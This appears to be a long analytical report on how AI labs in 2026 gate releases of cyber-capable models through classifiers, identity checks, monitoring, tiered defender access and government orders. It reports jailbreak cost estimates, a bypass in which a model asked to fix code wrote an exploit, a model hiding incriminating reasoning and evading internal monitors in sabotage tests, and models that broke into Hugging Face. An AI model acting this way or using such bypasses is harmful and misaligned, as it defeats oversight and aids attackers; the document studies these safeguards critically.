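Events after the repairs also suggest that the labs had more to do than clear a backlog. Most of Anthropic's teams had met their exit criteria by early summer, but in July the company discovered that it had overlooked outside tests. OpenAI restarted its large run in late August and had to pause training again in September. The models were improving throughout, and each new generation can make a previously tolerable weakness serious enough to require a halt. Poor engineering could also explain the later problems, since a careful review might have found both gaps the first time.

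In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues against the assumption that good operations and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligent AI the company is racing to build. If he is right, the repairs of 2026 may have been enough to restart training on current models without bringing the labs much closer to training their successors safely.

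## Releases held back until safeguards are good enough

Misuse safeguards can determine whether a developer releases a model to the public. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable, a safeguarded version of its most cyber-capable model. Anthropic judged the same model without safeguards, Mythos 5, too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If users can easily bypass the safeguards, Fable carries much the same risk as Mythos 5.

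### What a lab needs before general sale

Behind the model's own refusals, a lab needs misuse classifiers, checks on who is using the model, monitoring, and a way to withdraw access.

Classifiers run during a conversation, so they can block an answer before the user receives it. Some examine the text, and with GPT-5.6, OpenAI added others that examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal a harmful task even when the wording hides it.

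Account checks are necessary because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. Even a request to repair a program can help an attacker, because the repair shows where the flaw was. A lab that knows who is asking can treat attackers and defenders differently. OpenAI sets Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

Monitoring covers many requests together, since an attacker can split an operation into steps that each look harmless. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used its coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recounts this campaign and presents a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds, recording whether the request may be harmful, what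 kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, the method has detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Some business customers do not allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, which makes patterns across requests harder to see. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers, which Anthropic opened for public testing in November. The tool looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

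Withdrawing access matters because attackers can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of an attacker's requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. If the lab closes the account after the third blocked request, the chance falls to about 14%, but an attacker who can open seven accounts raises it to about 66%. Closing accounts achieves little unless the lab also makes new ones hard to get.

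Each of these layers works only on the traffic it covers. Constantin (2026) reported in the news article *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to misuse a model, but the gap lasted nearly a year at a company that has invested heavily in these classifiers.

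### How strict to make a classifier

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the lab chooses the score above which requests are blocked. A lower cut-off stops more attackers and also more people doing legitimate security work.

Suppose a model receives one million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 come from attackers and 999,000 from legitimate users. The lab can choose among three settings, with these invented error rates:

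| Setting | Share of attackers' requests blocked | Share of legitimate requests blocked | Attackers' requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.5% | 200 | 4,995 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 50 | 49,950 |

Going from the loose setting to medium stops 100 more of the attackers' requests and blocks 14,985 more legitimate ones, or about 150 for each attack request stopped. Going from medium to strict stops another 50 attack requests and blocks another 29,970 legitimate ones, or about 600 each. At the strict setting, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests come from attackers.

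The right setting depends on how much worse it is to help an attacker than to turn away a legitimate user. The medium setting is best if helping an attacker is 300 times as bad, and the strict setting is best if it is 1,000 times as bad. A model that can find zero-days makes each missed attack more harmful, so a lab that keeps the same classifier has to accept more false alarms as its models get stronger.

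A better classifier eases the trade-off. If it blocked 95% of the attackers' requests and only 0.5% of the legitimate ones, it would let through 50 attack requests and turn away 4,995 legitimate ones. Changing a cut-off is quick, but improving a classifier takes research, data and testing, which can delay a release.

Account checks can achieve a similar gain without a better classifier. Suppose the lab verifies the defenders who send 90% of the legitimate requests and exempts them from the classifier. The strict setting then applies to only the remaining 99,900 legitimate requests and blocks 4,995 of them, the same number that the loose setting blocked before. But an attacker who takes over a verified account also avoids the classifier.

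Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, it would flag 780 of the 1,000 attack requests in the example and 9,990 legitimate ones. However, the published rates cover all kinds of misuse, not just attack requests, and they measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Claude makes the assessment after it has answered, so a flag can start an investigation but cannot prevent the first answer. False alarms are therefore more tolerable, because they take up an investigator's time rather than interrupting a customer's work.

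The labs say they have erred on the side of strictness. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios in June that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with its release of the safer Mythos. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt tasks unrelated to security, including long-running agent tasks. Starting strict makes sense because a lab can loosen a classifier later but cannot take back an exploit its model has helped someone write.

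### Astra's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. The delay was OpenAI's own decision, although the US government had played a part in delaying GPT-5.6.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as it had feared. It released the model two days later, basing its case for release on the safeguards it had strengthened and tested in the meantime.

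OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes several safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks and to refuse more when the system flags a user as potentially high risk. Classifiers back up the refusals. Before release, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and attacked the model with its latest automated tools. It also set up a team to respond around the clock to new jailbreaks.

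A second group of safeguards guards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who reach the model through their own software, the task ends. OpenAI based this system on the one it had built for its own staff after the Hugging Face incident.

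OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use them, with approved defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Critical rating applies to the model with those abilities available, and the version on general sale was meant to be much less useful to an attacker.

The test results support the release only in part. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI notes that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed test set specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models' low scores are partly due to the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the test fairer. OpenAI also ran the tests without the classifiers, so the full product should do better than the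 model alone.

Another set of tests used an automated attacker that could read Astra's answers and adjust its next message. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts. It did better than earlier models.

Monitoring had become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating content there. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI responds that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model is better at hiding what it does.

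OpenAI seems to have recognised this. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also told readers to consider the signs that Astra can recognise when it is being evaluated.

### How much the labs' safeguards differ

Each lab usually compares a new model with its previous one. That shows whether its safeguards have improved, but not whether they are strong. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models under identical conditions.

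FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each model. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as hacking or biological weapons.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | More than $14,000; none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | More than $14,000; none found |
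| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all areas; $24 for hacking alone |

The strongest safeguards cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as Grok's. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. A lab with weak safeguards could copy much of what its competitors do without waiting for a scientific advance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment, so catching up may still take a while.

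The dollar figures are a rough guide to security, and FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A skilled attacker might defeat the two strongest models for less than $14,000, or by a method that FAR.AI did not try.

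GPT-5.6 Sol's result also shows why a lab should not judge a release by the model's refusals alone. The model often complied with jailbreak prompts when OpenAI tested it without the other safeguards, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two tests used different prompts, but the classifiers probably explain much of the difference.

Safeguards vary widely between companies, which limits what one careful lab can achieve by holding a model back. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok for the price of a meal. Strict safeguards on the most capable model are still worthwhile because they force attackers to use a weaker one. These safeguards lose most of their value once another company sells a similarly capable model with poor safeguards.

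### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Four months after FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough for more capable models. In a November 30 statement quoted by Johnson, Amodei said that the pause in general releases had delayed some launches and that the misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard those models require.

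Anthropic did not say when the pause began, but it had released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the pause was probably no more than three weeks old when Amodei disclosed it. Anthropic also did not say which kinds of misuse the classifiers failed to catch, how good they have to become, or when it expects to finish. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether Anthropic makes its next release because the classifiers improved or because it lowered its standard.

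Better testing may have helped to reveal the problem. In October, Anthropic finished the automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built the system because existing tests could not simulate the most sophisticated attackers. A lab that starts testing against stronger attackers can find its safeguards inadequate even if they have not changed. Anthropic has not said that this happened, and it has not announced an equivalent system for hacking.

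This is a fairly pure case of security capacity holding back a release. The models exist, and Anthropic said it wasn't selling them because its classifiers were inadequate. It could release the models now with the classifiers set to block many more requests, but if the classifiers are poor at telling attackers from defenders, that might block so much legitimate work that few customers would want the models.

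Anthropic separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. The main concern inside a lab is what the model might do by itself, so better misuse classifiers would not have ended this limit. OpenAI similarly required Astra to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before offering it more widely to its own staff as a coding agent.

Delaying a release costs a lab revenue, whereas restricting internal use deprives its staff of the model's help with research, including research on the next model. Anthropic now plans to accept a small loss of this help regularly. According to Lotz, it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two weeks is long enough to run more tests, but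 too short for most of the security upgrades a lab might find it needs.

### Never releasing the strongest models

Some people at the labs doubt that better safeguards will ever make certain models safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

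One proposal is to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. This would prevent misuse by customers, since outsiders would have no access to a model to jailbreak. It would also prevent competitors from training models on its answers. The lab would not need to find a classifier setting that stops attackers without driving away defenders. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) quotes Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, as calling it a "basic concept" that nobody should release a technology that no one can control.

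A model nobody can control is also dangerous inside the lab. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. The models that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased, which supports this view. An internal model can also be stolen. Holding back release addresses the risk from customers, but these sources worry most about the models' own behaviour. If they are right that these models resist containment, the employees who want to stop training have the more consistent position.

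Labs could also sell what a model produces without selling access to the model. Mills describes products for business, science and mathematics, with the frontier model staying inside the company. This suits mathematics well because mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that helped produce it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and others can check that proof without access to the model. A lab could similarly send a software maker the fix for a flaw. The arrangement works less well when customers need to give the model open-ended tasks, because the lab then has to judge their requests much as it does now.

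Keeping the strongest models internal could also leave the public unaware of what exists. A release usually comes with a system card, and it lets outsiders such as FAR.AI test the safeguards and ordinary users see what AI can do. Without releases, people would depend on leaks, employees willing to talk, and whatever the labs chose to publish. After Mills's report appeared, US Representative Greg Casar called for oversight of the labs and wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

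Labs can tell the public about a model without selling it. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating almost four weeks before release, and both companies have published mathematical results from unreleased models. But a mathematical breakthrough is good publicity, and a lab has less reason to disclose that it cannot contain a model. When a company sells a model, customers and journalists can at least examine it. If the model stays internal, the public would have to rely on a published safety report, and someone outside the company would need enough access to check it.

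## Limited access to cyber-capable models

Under restricted access, a lab releases a model only to organisations or people that the lab or a government has approved. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with their cyber-capable models. Defenders often need a model to find flaws and write exploits, but the safeguards on the public versions block much of that work.

### How a defender gets access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes three tiers. Two are for red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking their own or a client's systems with permission.

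| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

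Anthropic first checks who is applying. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers, and can show a recent report or client reference.

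Applicants must also secure their own accounts against takeover. Defense Access requires multifactor login and new access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant logins. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce the rule about keys through its software, but it relies on the applicant's word for background checks.

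Approval loosens only the safeguards against hacking, and those for biology and other fields stay in place. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks at different levels of access. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. An impostor who gets Red Team Access therefore gains far more than one who gets Defense Access. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

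Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove users who serve customers without separate approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

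Anthropic initially limited access to a much smaller group. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

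Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

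Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations to help maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after freely shared software. This split soon looked wrong, because flaws turned out to be harder to fix than to find.

| Software | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners', by May 2026 | More than 10,000 of high or critical severity | Not applicable | Not public |
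| Partners', April to July | At least 129,000 of all severities | Not applicable | Not public |
| Open-source, by May | 6,202 that the model rated high or critical | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source, by November | 37,966 of all severities | 5,087 | 629 |

The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. That estimate may be too high, since partners that found a lot had more reason to answer. Some individual results are easier to assess. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

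The open-source results are easier for outsiders to check. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical by May. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

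In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted just 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and said this looked like a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own dashboard and found 629 fixes. The number was higher because maintainers often repair a flaw without replying to the report. Neither count includes fixes that partners make in their own products. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

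VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger, but exploitation would also be rare if the programme worked, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

The complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, and if a project agrees, it sends some reports without checking them first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total.

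Anthropic has since cut the time before it discloses a serious flaw from 90 days to 30 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). This makes sense if attackers with their own models will soon find the same flaws, but it puts more pressure on maintainers, some of whom are overloaded volunteers. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

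### How Anthropic widened access

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for approved users. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both.

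By late August, business security teams could use Mythos 5 to scan their code for flaws, with safeguards and human review of the results (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers. One of the main purposes of the credits was to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes both measures.

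On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved the existing partners to its highest tier. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants in all three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Six months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use its successor. Most of the new users face safeguards that the Glasswing partners did not, so Anthropic has widened access to the model much more than access to its full hacking ability.

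### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with a broader group when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, letting individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID. In April, it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then-current model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.

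OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes granting access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating the process as much as possible. In practice, OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than this suggests. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, pointed out that users still had to apply separately for the strongest tools. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

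By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a popular web framework. When an ordinary user asks for a working exploit, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a tool for spotting affected versions. GPT-5.5 writes the exploit for a verified defender, along with a test server to try it on, but will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds a tool for attacking the live site and tests it locally. OpenAI required stronger account security from people who used the most permissive models.

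In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Its November successor, GPT-6 Cyber, was both more permissive and more capable. It wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated it Critical, the same rating it gave Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which should make accidents less likely but may not stop a user who lies about those limits.

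By late 2026, OpenAI offered looser safeguards to a broad group of verified defenders but restricted its highest level of access to a narrow one. It was opening Astra's advanced hacking features in stages through its Daybreak programme. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI planned to extend it to everyone in Daybreak Red, its highest tier of access. The figures OpenAI gave in April do not show how many defenders can use its strongest hacking model.

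### The case for a head start

Attackers can exploit the flaws a new model finds sooner than defenders can fix them, so restricting access lets defenders start first. Willison (2026) accepted this argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months of June, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

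A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix flaws before it ends. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws, and its makers get a model that can find them six months before attackers get a similar one (the numbers are invented). The model finds 300 flaws a month, so it finds them all within four months. If engineers can fix 50 a month, 700 are still open when the head start ends. Doubling the rate of repair would reduce that number to 400, but finding flaws faster would not reduce it at all. Glasswing's experience with open-source software looks much like this example.

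The list of unfixed flaws also creates a new risk, because an attacker could steal it and learn of flaws that nobody may have known about before the head start. This is another reason for labs to spend more on fixing flaws than on finding them. Large companies that can quickly repair their own code gain the most from early access.

### Who chooses, and who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two labs help decide which security companies can compete. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners, so rivals without access had to compete with them using a weaker model. The labs may have chosen sensibly, but they sell to many of the companies they choose, and no outsider has to approve their choices.

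Most defenders were outside the programme. In June, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. As HaystackID noted, defenders outside the programme have to plan for the same threats without access to the tool.

Anthropic responds that everyone who uses a partner's software benefits from the partner's fixes. This is partly convincing, since a hospital does not need Mythos to benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and no partner will find the mistakes in the hospital's own network. Meserole expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt small operators like this hospital most. Since October, such operators have been able to apply for Defense Access, if they have staff with the time and skill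 to use it.

Organisations outside the United States have had less access. Before October, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some verified US organisations, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Anthropic also reviews each application for its highest tier with the US government. This may deter foreign operators of critical systems, who would have to tell another country's government what they want to test and why.

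Giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 it is about 63%, and with thousands a leak is almost certain. The limited release of Mythos Preview had its first leak on the day it began.

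A programme with thousands of members can still be reasonably safe if the lab notices misuse quickly and gives most members only the access they need, because the lab can close a leaked account and review what the intruder did. This is a good argument for tiered access. It is also an argument for requiring data retention, although some defenders have good reasons to keep their data private.

### The complaint from Hugging Face

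After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first tried to work out what the intruder had done by using leading AI models through the providers' commercial services. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

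Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including passwords and keys, inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

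David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. He said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The company has an interest in the dispute because its business depends on open models, but its description of the problem is specific and plausible.

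Verified-access programmes should solve this problem, and both labs already had them in July. OpenAI's covered malware analysis as early as May. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied to either programme. The case may therefore show that too few defenders had enrolled, as well as that the safeguards were too indiscriminate.

Anthropic's rules now fit such cases better, though it has not said that Hugging Face's complaint prompted the change. The October version of Defense Access explicitly covers incident response and sets a two-day target for decisions. Some decisions come sooner. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case in which Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. But the intruder at Hugging Face spread through several groups of computers over a weekend, so a company that applies only after an attack begins may still get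 access too late.

*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic introduced misuse monitoring for customers who do not let it keep their conversations. This partly addresses the concern about sensitive data, but the data still has to reach the model, so it does not offer the same protection as running a model in-house.

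A defender who has not enrolled would probably have much the same trouble today. Anthropic's public models still block most security work, and Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes be wrongly refused. Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready is therefore still sound, especially since a lab or a government can suspend access at short notice.

### Other ways to choose

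One possible rule is to give access first to whoever maintains the most critical software. Anthropic used a version of this in June, when it estimated that, for most of its new partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The rule makes good use of a short head start, because one fix protects many users. But it favours large companies that already have good security teams. A regional water company would never qualify by size, although an attack on it could be deadly.

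Another approach is to publish criteria and admit everyone who meets them. OpenAI argued for this in April, and Anthropic's guide now lists the evidence it accepts. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot and let applicants prepare. But they favour people with formal certificates over skilled amateurs, and they test identity and experience better than intentions. Labs can also publish criteria and still use their discretion. Anthropic, for example, says that meeting its criteria does not guarantee approval for Red Team Access.

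A neutral body, rather than the labs, could decide who gets access to cyber-capable models. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organisation, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, but it did not say that this organisation should choose who gets access to its models. A body with that power could hear appeals and apply the same rules to every lab, but it would need technical staff and would have to decide quickly enough to be useful during an attack. The labs would also have to accept decisions that made them lose customers.

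Some of these disputes matter less if defenders can benefit from a model without direct access to it. Small organisations that would never pass the checks can receive fixes from a lab or buy defensive tools that security companies build on a restricted model. Anthropic accepts applications for such tools if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet allow products that let customers prompt the model.

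## Government power over release and access

A lab does not always have the final say over who may use its models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led it to withdraw two models three days after their release. Most of the US government's other involvement in releases is voluntary, at least formally. These are the main measures as of early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
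|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for labs | Government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| US export controls | Binding | A licence requirement for giving foreign nationals access |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Company promises on controls, audits and board oversight |
| California law | Binding, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
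| New York law | Binding from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois bill | Passed in 2026 | Incident reports and yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Inspections, fines and limits on sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | Government orders to shut down a dangerous model |

### The June executive order

Under the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, national security agencies design a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether a model has crossed it. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and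 the government choose together. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

How much the 30 days delay a release depends on when they start. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced that it might be Critical, so a full review that began with the announcement would have ended three days after the release. A review that began when OpenAI settled the rating, two days before the release, would have ended four weeks after it. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results, but it makes the review more likely to delay the release.

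The order also addresses the shortage of repairs that slowed Project Glasswing. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to confirm newly found flaws and decide which to fix first. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The labs' own programmes reached small operators like these last.

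### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A lab that could do this could have kept serving Americans.

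The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

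If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners only what they could get elsewhere. But officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what the technique might lead to. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, and a method that produces one harmless answer might, with more work, produce a dangerous one. Anthropic replied that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

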